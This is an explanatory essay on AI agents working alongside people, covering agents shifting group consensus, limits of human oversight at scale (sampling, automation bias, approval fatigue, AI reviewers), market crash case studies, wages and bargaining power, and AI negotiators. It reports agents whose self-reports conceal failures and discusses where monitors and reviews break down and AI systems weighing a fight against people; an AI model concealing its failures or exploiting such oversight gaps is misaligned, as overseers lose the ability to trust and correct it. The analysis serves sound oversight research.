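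Each researcher also worked in an AI session that the others couldn't see, and one participant wrote that "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work". Reading speed explains much of this difference. If four people each get 2,000 words from an AI system every ten minutes, each needs 25 minutes to read what the other three received in that time.

Meanwhile, an automated system produced a complete draft on the same question without help. Nobody graded its draft or the teams' papers, so the trial doesn't show which approach worked better. The trial also had no teams without AI, and a 100-minute deadline would make almost anyone skip some checking. The gaps in the log may only mean the observers couldn't keep up.

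AI systems can also change what a group agrees on. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents into groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members described the same abstract shape to a randomly chosen partner, then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of the descriptions in the last round.

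| AI agents in the group | Consensus | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | Probably the agents |
| 8 | 0.53 | The people |
| 12 | 0.59 | The people |
| 18 | 0.73 | The people |

A few AI agents helped people to agree, but adding more disrupted the group until there were enough agents to lead it. People-led groups used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while agent-led groups used "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The agents had an advantage because their descriptions were similar from the start and changed less from round to round. People were reluctant to adopt a description they thought came from an AI. With 18 agents, they became less reluctant but were also less happy with the result.

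The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other settings. Chen and colleagues used only one family of models, and when they put a weaker version into the groups with eight agents, consensus rose back to 0.73. Telling the agents to adapt more to their partners reduced the agents' influence on the ideas, relative to their influence on the wording, by 43% without weakening the consensus. An organisation with many AI members can therefore stay under human leadership more easily if it designs them to give way, but it can't assume that people will lead just because they are present.

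### AI that helps people coordinate

AI could also reduce the communication burden that limits human groups. If 10,000 employees each write 2,000 words a day, one person would need about 35 working weeks to read one day's output. An AI system could read it in about 20 minutes and tell each employee about the few items that concern them.

Weyl gives an older example of the same idea, Japan's Kaizen system, in which factory workers who understood how their step fitted into the whole process could improve it. But nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers had to guess which information mattered most. An AI system could make that choice separately for each worker and answer questions afterwards.

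The drawback of private explanations is that people often need to know what the others know. Weyl calls this **common knowledge**, meaning that I know something, you know that I know it, I know that you know that, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can rely on the others to admit it until a child laughs in public. Similarly, if ten thousand employees each read a private summary, they could be well informed and still not know what their colleagues had read.

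Some tools let everyone in a group see the others' opinions. Weyl cites Polis, used in Taiwan, which shows how people's posts fall into ideological clusters and where views that seem opposed overlap. For research teams, Sankaran and Banerjee propose AI systems that connect members' separate sessions, point out disagreements and put important claims to the whole team before it decides. They have not yet tested whether this produces better research. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI mediator helped groups reach a consensus.

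These tools mostly address ignorance and misunderstanding, and do less about Olson's free-rider problem. Agents that negotiate on people's behalf might help with that by making it easier to agree on who pays what.

### When people slow the work and when they improve it

How much people slow down AI systems depends largely on how often the work has to wait for them. Suppose agents carry out a job in 100 steps of one minute each. If a person spends ten minutes checking every step, the job takes 1,100 minutes instead of 100. If the person spends half an hour setting the task and half an hour checking the result, it takes 160 minutes. A competitor that used no people would be 11 times faster in the first case but only 1.6 times faster in the second.

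Drexler uses a similar distinction to argue that competition won't force people to give up control of strategy. In markets and on battlefields, the need to react quickly can justify letting AI systems handle tactics. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually leave more time, so people can choose among options that AI advisers have prepared. This works only if the tactical decisions don't settle the strategic question first. For example, automated trading could ruin a bank within minutes, before its directors had time to respond.

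People can improve an AI system's work when they have information the system lacks. Cui and Yasseri cite a study in which people used information about the context to adjust an AI system's decisions. Even a much less accurate person can help if their mistakes differ from the system's. Suppose a person's errors are on average twice as large as a model's and unrelated to them. Combining the two estimates, with 80% of the weight on the model's and 20% on the person's, reduces the variance of the error by 20%. Adding a second, equally good model instead reduces it by only about 12% if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, the figure for forecasts by models from different companies.

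If the model's and the person's estimates get equal weight, the variance of the combined estimate is 25% higher than that of the model alone. A team that gives everyone an equal say can therefore do worse than its best member, even when everyone has something to contribute. If the model's and the person's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person's estimate should get no weight.

Trust is another reason to keep people involved. Grace notes that nobody understands AI systems well enough to be sure how they will behave, so an employer may prefer people with tools where the agents' advantage is small.

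People also have to say what they want done. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to become a larger part of human work, and compare it to outsourcing software, where specifying the product takes a surprising amount of the effort. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that even if people could add no useful thinking to a superintelligence, it would still take people to get results from it that people find worthwhile. It may not take many people, though, and none of them would be on the staff of Patel's firm.

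## Can people oversee work done at this speed and scale?

Spending half an hour checking a finished job hardly slows a team of agents down, but it may be far too little time to find out what they did. **Oversight** is people's ability to see what AI systems do, judge it, and intervene in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control in similar terms, as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing fails when information arrives late or lacks detail. Decision-making fails when people freeze or stick to a rigid rule, and intervention fails when it comes at the wrong moment.

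Scale mostly makes it harder for people to see what is happening, because there is more to read, while speed mostly makes it harder for them to step in. Both leave people less time to understand each thing they review.

### How much is there to read?

If 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, together they produce 2.25 million words a minute. Keeping up would take more than 9,000 people, each reading 238 words a minute without pause. Agents also work nights and weekends, so an employer whose staff work 40 hours a week would need about 40,000 readers.

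Reading only the finished product would take far fewer people than reading everything the agents write. The agents that built Carlini's compiler wrote about 140 tokens for every one they kept, and at that ratio fewer than 70 people could read all of the finished product. But an agent that deletes a file or sends private data to an outside server may leave no trace in the product. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer would have to follow, including the agent's reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools and its exchanges with other parts of the system. Much of this is dense, and some of it changes or disappears before anyone can look at it. The reading speed of 238 words a minute is also for ordinary prose, and most people check code or contracts more slowly.

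### Checking a sample

Tax authorities don't audit everyone, and an operator could likewise have people check a random share of what agents do. If reviewers check a share s of all actions, and k of the actions are harmful, the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

| Harmful acts | Chance of finding at least one if reviewers check 1% | If they check 10% |
|---|---|---|
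| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Sampling is therefore better at finding habits than single events. Because instances of a model are copies, a bad habit tends to appear in many of them. When Cursor's coding model learned to issue broken commands, for example, even a small sample of its work would soon have included some. But an agent can do serious damage with a single action, such as deleting a company's backups, and a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it.

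The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful act they check. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful acts falls from 63% to 39%. Reviewers can raise this chance by checking dangerous kinds of action more often than others, for example every large payment but hardly any spelling corrections, though someone has to know beforehand which kinds are dangerous. Unless the system holds each sampled action until a reviewer approves it, the reviewer finds the harm only after it has happened.

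### Understanding what the agents did

Reviewers with the right record may still not know whether the work is good. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that software is relatively easy to assess because programs can check much of it automatically and errors show up quickly. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner's judgement, and a long-term plan may have no right answer to compare it with.

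Even in software, people take shortcuts when they check an AI agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are reasonable ways to save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a bug.

People who supervise a reliable system also get little practice at spotting its failures. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A reviewer who looks at 200 actions a day sees an error about once a week if one action in 1,000 is wrong, but only about once every two years if one in 100,000 is wrong. A reviewer who goes that long without seeing an error may well stop looking.

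Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents weakens the skills that overseers need. The worry is plausible, but theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, is only loosely related to supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. Nobody seems to have followed people supervising AI agents long enough to measure how the supervisors' skills change.

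### The Flash Crash

Stock markets had to deal with machines that outpace their supervisors long before AI agents existed. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official findings, published that September by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so a burst of trading made it sell faster even while prices collapsed.

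Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the price of the contracts fell 5.1%, and orders to buy them shrank to less than 1% of what they had been that morning. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares kept falling for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% higher or lower than at 2:40. The selling program kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

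Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within milliseconds, didn't cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants.

The pause lasted five seconds, long enough for an average adult to read 20 words, so nobody can have used it to work out what was happening. The regulators needed almost five months to explain 36 minutes of trading. The pause probably helped because it interrupted the selling and gave buyers, many of them also programs, a chance to return.

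### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new kind of order accidentally activated it. Because of a change in 2005, the old code no longer detected when it had completed an order, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

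From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the fault. They generally didn't read messages of that type, and the problem was still there when the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring program raised no alarms, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new trades were coming from.

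When Knight's staff did step in, they made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old code there as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a faulty system, and that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the episode.

### The safeguards that followed

The United States already had market-wide "circuit breakers" in 2010, but they required a 10% fall and the market fell only 9%, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Regulators have since lowered the triggers. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a 20% fall stops it until the next day.

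The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes separate protections for individual shares. From June 2010, a sharp move in a share's price triggered a five-minute pause in trading. A later system, due to start in April 2013, blocks trades too far from the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading if the price doesn't return to the permitted range within 15 seconds.

The main safeguard in Knight's case was a rule, in force before the loss, that required brokers to have controls to stop erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule, and Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and risk controls.

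The market-wide circuit breakers tripped four times in March 2020. The SEC concluded that they worked as designed and didn't appear to harm the market, but it found the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive. People set the triggers in advance and software applies them, so nobody has to notice the danger in time. This works for a market because a falling price is easy to measure, but there is no such number for an agent giving customers bad legal advice.

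### When approval becomes a formality

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

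Other experiments found less of this bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and people at the West Point military academy made an identification, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and people at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, which is also a failure of oversight. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook problems that the AI system doesn't mention, which may be the more common error when agents do most of the work.

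*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. Several of the studies that found it had paid online workers, who earn more by hurrying, to judge things they knew little about and had no stake in. Automation bias therefore seems to depend heavily on the reviewer's knowledge and incentives.

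Even an expert who approves an agent's actions all day may have reason to hurry. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and compares two programs that decide when a coding agent must ask for permission. One prompts the user five times, while the other prompts the user hundreds of times, until the user clicks "approve" without reading. If the second program forwards 99% of harmful actions but its tired user stops only 20% of those, it prevents about 20% of the harm. If the first forwards only 70% but its alert user stops 90% of those, it prevents 63%.

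*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request didn't tell the user enough. For example, a prompt may ask permission to run a setup script without showing what the script will do. The reports only cover cases where harm occurred, so we can't use them to estimate how often approval prevents it.

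*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt their agents more often. They still pay attention, then, and may have learned when to check what their agents are doing.

Experience doesn't help reviewers if requests keep arriving faster than anyone can check them. If a proper check takes three minutes and 100 requests arrive every hour, a reviewer must either let the backlog grow by 80 an hour or spend only 36 seconds on each request. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality whenever the volume of requests persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity.

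One way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI system's recommendation. This takes longer, however. Explanations are less dependable because they can also increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the AI system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

### Can AI systems do the reviewing?

AI systems can read as fast as other AI systems write. At the reading speed worked out earlier, three instances could read everything 1,000 agents write. The text would fill a million-token context window every 20 seconds, so the operator would have to divide it among instances, and no single reviewer would see all of it.

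People would still have to investigate the alarms that an AI reviewer raises. Suppose the 1,000 agents each act every ten seconds, for a total of 360,000 actions an hour, and ten of those actions are harmful. A reviewer that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions would raise about 3,600 alarms an hour. If each alarm took a person three minutes to investigate, the work would occupy 180 people, and only about one alarm in 400 would be real. These people would probably soon start to ignore the alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, three people could handle the work.

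AI reviewers may also share the errors of the agents they review. If one reviewer catches 90% of errors and a second catches 90% of what remains, only 1% get through. But if the second is a copy of the first, nearly 10% may get through. AI reviewers may themselves have a form of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether models that look for security flaws rely too much on a scanning program's reports that code is safe, and tests whether the remedies that help people also help the models.

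An operator can measure how good a reviewer is by planting known faults in the work, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into the images that baggage screeners check. This works for both human and AI reviewers, and gives bored human reviewers something to find. But it only measures how well reviewers catch the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Still, with thousands of agents, AI review seems unavoidable, and people would spend much of their time checking the AI reviewers.

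### Slowing the work down

An operator could also slow the agents to a speed that people can follow, but few operators would accept such a large slowdown. For 100 people to read everything the 1,000 agents write, the agents would have to run at about 1% of their normal speed.

Approval points take less of people's time if they apply only to actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an e-mail, and not to changes an agent can reverse, such as those to a file with a backup. The Singapore Consensus describes an Amazon system in which a user either confirms a proposed action or takes over to change the details, and cites Microsoft's view that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. If one in 10,000 of the 360,000 hourly actions needed a ten-minute review, six people could do the reviews. If one in 1,000 did, it would take 60 people.

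Pauses help only if people can use the time. In the 15 minutes of a market-wide halt, an official can read about 3,600 words, or read a summary and talk to colleagues. In March 2020, exchange staff and regulators opened a conference call before each halt began. But when circuit breakers were first triggered, in October 1997, the market started falling again after the half-hour halt and triggered a second one.

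A company that slows its own agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because a market-wide halt stops trading on all of them at once. Most users of AI agents have no such arrangement.

### Records, replays and stop buttons

Agents are easier to supervise than employees in one respect, because an operator can keep a complete log of their work and replay any part of it. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, investigators can restore it to the moment before the decision, change one line of its instructions, and run it a hundred times to see what it does. But a replay isn't always exact, because the websites and people the agent dealt with may respond differently.

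The attack on Hugging Face shows that records of agents' messages are useful but hard to review. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If these averaged 50 words, one person would need about 245 hours to read them. Three investigators working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them, so they could hardly have read every message themselves. They still established why the agents had acted. But the attack had gone on for several days, and people can only use records to stop an attack if they read them while it is happening.

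An agent's account of its own work is also less reliable than a log of the commands it ran and the payments it made. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour, and that its reports can conceal failures.

An operator can halt thousands of AI instances within seconds, whereas managers can't stop a human workforce that quickly. Knowing when to halt them is harder, as Knight's engineers found, and so is knowing what will break if the agents stop halfway through a job. An operator can also halt only its own organisation's agents. Reid and colleagues point out that a company which runs all the agents in a system can control the whole system, but loses that control once other companies' agents take part.

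If agents exchanged internal states instead of text, as they do in latent communication, reviewers couldn't read the messages or search them for a word like "password", because each message would consist of thousands of numbers. The operator could still log every number and replay or halt the agents. A model might translate the numbers into English, but people would have little to check the translation against. Operators who need to supervise their agents therefore have good reason to insist on text.

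### The legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk (the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text). Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state, and providers must enable them to stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

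None of this applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Agents that write ordinary software will mostly fall outside both groups.

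Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't specify how many decisions one person may supervise or how many errors that person must catch. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that such rules assume reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, however much there is. An employer could give one person 10,000 automated decisions to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than three seconds for each. A regulator could argue that this isn't effective oversight, but couldn't cite a numerical limit in the article. The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias probably won't help much either, because a reviewer with so little time per decision can hardly act on a warning, and the experiments suggest that effort, expertise and incentives affect the bias.

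## What happens to human bargaining power?

A right to oversee AI systems, like any legal right, is worth little unless someone has a reason to enforce it. Employers and governments respect people's rights and pay for their work partly because they need people's cooperation. This need gives people **bargaining power**, the ability to get good terms, which depends on how well each side would do without a deal.

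### Splitting a surplus

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard formula in 1950. Suppose two sides can produce something worth S together, and would get d₁ and d₂ if they failed to agree. Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of their gains, (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂). If they are dividing money, each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever remains:

x₁ = d₁ + ½(S − d₁ − d₂).

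Suppose an employer and its workers produce 100 together. If neither gets anything without a deal and they split the gain equally, each gets 50. Then suppose the employer could get 80 by using copied AI workers instead, after paying for the computers. A deal with the human workers then adds only 20, so an equal split of that gain leaves the employer with 90 and the workers with 10. The workers keep their jobs and produce as much as before, but their pay falls by four fifths, a loss that would not show up in layoff figures.

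Some economists prefer models in which the two sides take turns making offers. In these models, the workers may only have to match the 80, which leaves them 20 instead of 10, still far less than 50.

The ability to copy AI systems also weakens strikes. A firm can easily keep working when one programmer in a hundred quits, but its work stops when all hundred walk out, because it can't hire and train that many people at once. An employer who can start a hundred AI instances the same afternoon has much less to fear from a strike.

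### Copying and wages

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that copying would push wages down to the cost of running a copy. As Sotala summarises the argument, owners keep adding copies as long as each new one earns more than its upkeep, which drives the wage down to that level. If a copy costs $2 an hour to run, no employer will pay a person more than $2 an hour for the same work.

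Machines can raise wages as well as lower them, and Hanson models both effects in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. A machine that does one job makes the remaining jobs more valuable, as spreadsheets did for people who interpret accounts. While machines that could replace people are too expensive to build, wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, a person earns no more than a machine that does the same work, and wages fall as fast as computer prices. If these prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumes, a wage of $32 an hour would fall to $1 within ten years, while world output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

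*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also ties wages to computing power but reaches a less pessimistic result. Computing power that replaces a person can't do anything else at the same time, so using it has a cost. If it takes $60 of computing to reproduce an hour of a nurse's work, a nurse can earn up to $60 an hour. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI. People may also keep some work that isn't needed for growth, such as crafts or hospitality, but this work pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise firms would automate it.

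Even so, labour's share of income tends to zero in this model, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't keep pace. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. At that rate, ten billion brains would perform 10²⁶, so computing power would have to grow 100,000-fold before labour's share had to fall below half. It could fall much sooner if software can do a person's job with far fewer operations than a brain uses.

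Whether wages rise or fall depends largely on whether machines still complement people a little and whether land and materials run short as machines multiply. The economist Philip Trammell compares the possibilities in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The table applies three of his formulas to a world with 100 workers (W) whose machines (M) increase from 100 units to 9,900.

| Output | Meaning | Wage | Labour's share of output |
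|---|---|---|---|
| (√M + √W)² | Machines can do everything but still help people somewhat | Rises 5.5-fold | Falls from 50% to 9% |
| M + W | Machines are perfect substitutes for people | Doesn't change | Falls from 50% to 1% |
| √(M + W) | Machines are perfect substitutes, and resources are limited | Falls by 86% | Falls from 25% to 0.5% |

Labour's share falls in every case, but wages fall only in the last. Trammell doubts that limited resources matter much now, because only a small part of output pays for them. They could matter more in the world Hanson imagines, where billions of digital minds live in a space the size of a skyscraper and pay rents that most people couldn't afford. Trammell adds that wages can fall even without such crowding, because investors may stop buying the tools that make people productive if production without people becomes profitable enough.

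The historical record supports the optimists so far. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, including during electrification and the spread of computers. The paper predicts that AI will be different because it could also take over the new jobs that people moved into after earlier waves of automation. A stable national share can also hide large losses in particular occupations. If an occupation that receives 0.1% of all pay lost half of it, labour's share would fall by only 0.03 percentage points. Pay in the occupations where agents already do much of the work would be a better early sign.

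### Citizens and governments

Governments also need workers to tax, officials to administer the law and soldiers to fight. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence that people exert deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, from the influence they have simply because institutions can't run without them. The historian Charles Tilly argued that states' need for people's cooperation helped to make governments more responsive, and states that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey, which limits how much harm the dictator can do to the part of the population they come from.

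A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers, and used machines for policing and defence, would depend much less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments replace people because rivals that do so would otherwise overtake them, and their argument doesn't assume that any AI system seeks power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a coup has always needed many people's help, but a small group with enough loyal AI systems might manage without it.

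*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares income from AI with income from oil. Governments that live on oil money have little incentive to educate their people, and many don't. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that incentive further because, unlike oil, it doesn't run out. The risk of wells running dry gives oil states some reason to develop other industries.

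Even in oil states, the incentive doesn't determine the outcome. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen.

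Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's ruler shared oil money through a welfare state because he faced a threat of revolt. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that threat. If so, Oman is a poor guide to how an AI-funded autocracy would treat its people, and Norway is a better guide for countries that already have strong institutions. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic avoided this decline.

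Pensioners are another partial counterexample. Most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. They can vote, and younger voters expect to be old one day. People replaced by AI could vote too, and everyone who feared being replaced next would probably sympathize with them.

Trammell suggests that full automation might even lead to more redistribution. Taxing the owners of robots doesn't make the robots work less, so one argument against high taxes, that they discourage productive people from working, wouldn't apply. Such taxes could still discourage people from building more robots, and Drago and Laine worry that a state that taxed AI to pay its citizens an income would fall behind states that didn't.

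*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions such scenarios, noting that they combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is far from certain, because people who are losing their incomes can vote against data centres or strike in industries that still need them, which might slow or stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies which gain from automation can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. The outcome probably depends on speed, because voters need years to organise, while a company can replace a department in weeks.

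### Copies, votes and claims on resources

Copying would cause a different political problem if AI systems had rights of their own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds that are conscious, or have some other quality that makes their interests matter morally. If each had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win elections. A million copies that doubled every month would outnumber 250 million human voters after eight months.

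Welfare payments would have the same problem. Suppose a government pays 100 million people $12,000 a year each, or $1.2 trillion in total. If 900 million digital minds had an equal claim on the same budget, each recipient would get $1,200. A person couldn't live on that, though it might be enough to run a digital mind comfortably. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be worse for people, since the energy that supports one person for a month might support ten digital minds for a year.

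Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, such as quotas or a deposit large enough to support each new mind, and say that anyone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. They argue that such rules needn't be unfair to digital minds, because any society would adopt similar ones if people could clone themselves at will. They also think a generous compromise is possible, because if digital minds make the world enormously richer, people could live extremely well on 0.01% of its resources and leave the rest to the digital minds. Such an agreement would be hard to keep in force once people were a small minority.

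Copies of an AI system can affect politics even though no country lets them vote. Legislators pay attention to letters from the public partly because writing one takes somebody's time. An operator could have a million copies each write a different letter in an afternoon, and legislators would then have good reason to ignore all letters, including those from people. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that campaign finance laws and similar rules may need revision because they assume that large groups find it hard to coordinate.

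### Agents that negotiate for people

People can also lose out when AI agents bargain for them, if the other side has a better agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models in simulated sales of cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and they could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds.

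Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weak agent costs its user by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a sale for every pairing of agents, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. When both sides used the strong model, buyers got 6.1% off the retail price. Compared with that discounted price, buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent received 7 to 14% less, with an average of 9.5%. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on profit can be much larger. With a 9.5% lower price, a seller whose costs are 80% of the original price would lose nearly half its profit.

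Many buyers' agents revealed their budgets when asked, although the researchers had told them not to unless necessary. Sellers' agents then raised their offers towards that figure, and some buyers' agents accepted a price above retail. The smallest models also agreed to deals their users couldn't afford. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, partly because the researchers had set some budgets below the seller's cost.

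Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded real goods on people's behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents negotiated without consulting anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

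The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each participant an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of the price, whether buying or selling. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

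Participants didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on prices.

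In both experiments, a better agent got better terms although the user's alternatives stayed the same. Nash's equal split assumes equal skill. If the surplus were $20, an extra $2.68 would raise a seller's share from 50% to 63%. The stakes were low, the Anthropic participants were colleagues who volunteered, and today's cheap models may bargain better than Haiku 4.5 did. But the advantage would matter more to a large company, which could use the better agent in millions of deals, than to a person selling one bicycle. Competition would limit the damage, since a buyer whose agent compares ten sellers needs less skill at haggling.

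### Deals between people and AI systems

AI systems might one day bargain for themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if capable AI systems with goals of their own could own property, make contracts and sue. Without these rights, a system has nothing to lose by fighting, since people can already switch it off or retrain it at will. People who expect it to fight then have a reason to attack first. The two sides are again in a prisoner's dilemma, which Salib and Goldstein think trade could resolve.

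Suppose an AI system could expect to gain 30 from a fight. If it can't own anything, peace is worth nothing to it. If it can earn 10 a year from trade, and each year there is a 90% chance that the trade continues, peace is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, so the system does better by keeping the peace. But trade protects people only while they have something worth buying. If the gains from trade fell to 2 a year, peace would be worth 20, and the system would do better by fighting.

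A side that expects to become stronger also has trouble making believable promises. The political scientist James Fearon used this **commitment problem** in 1995 to help explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would. Suppose people and a group of AI systems have 100 a year to divide. The winner of a fight would get all of it permanently, but each side would lose 10 a year from the fighting. If people have an 80% chance of winning today, they can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 a year from fighting, and the AI systems can expect 10. Any deal that gives people between 70 and 90 is better for both.

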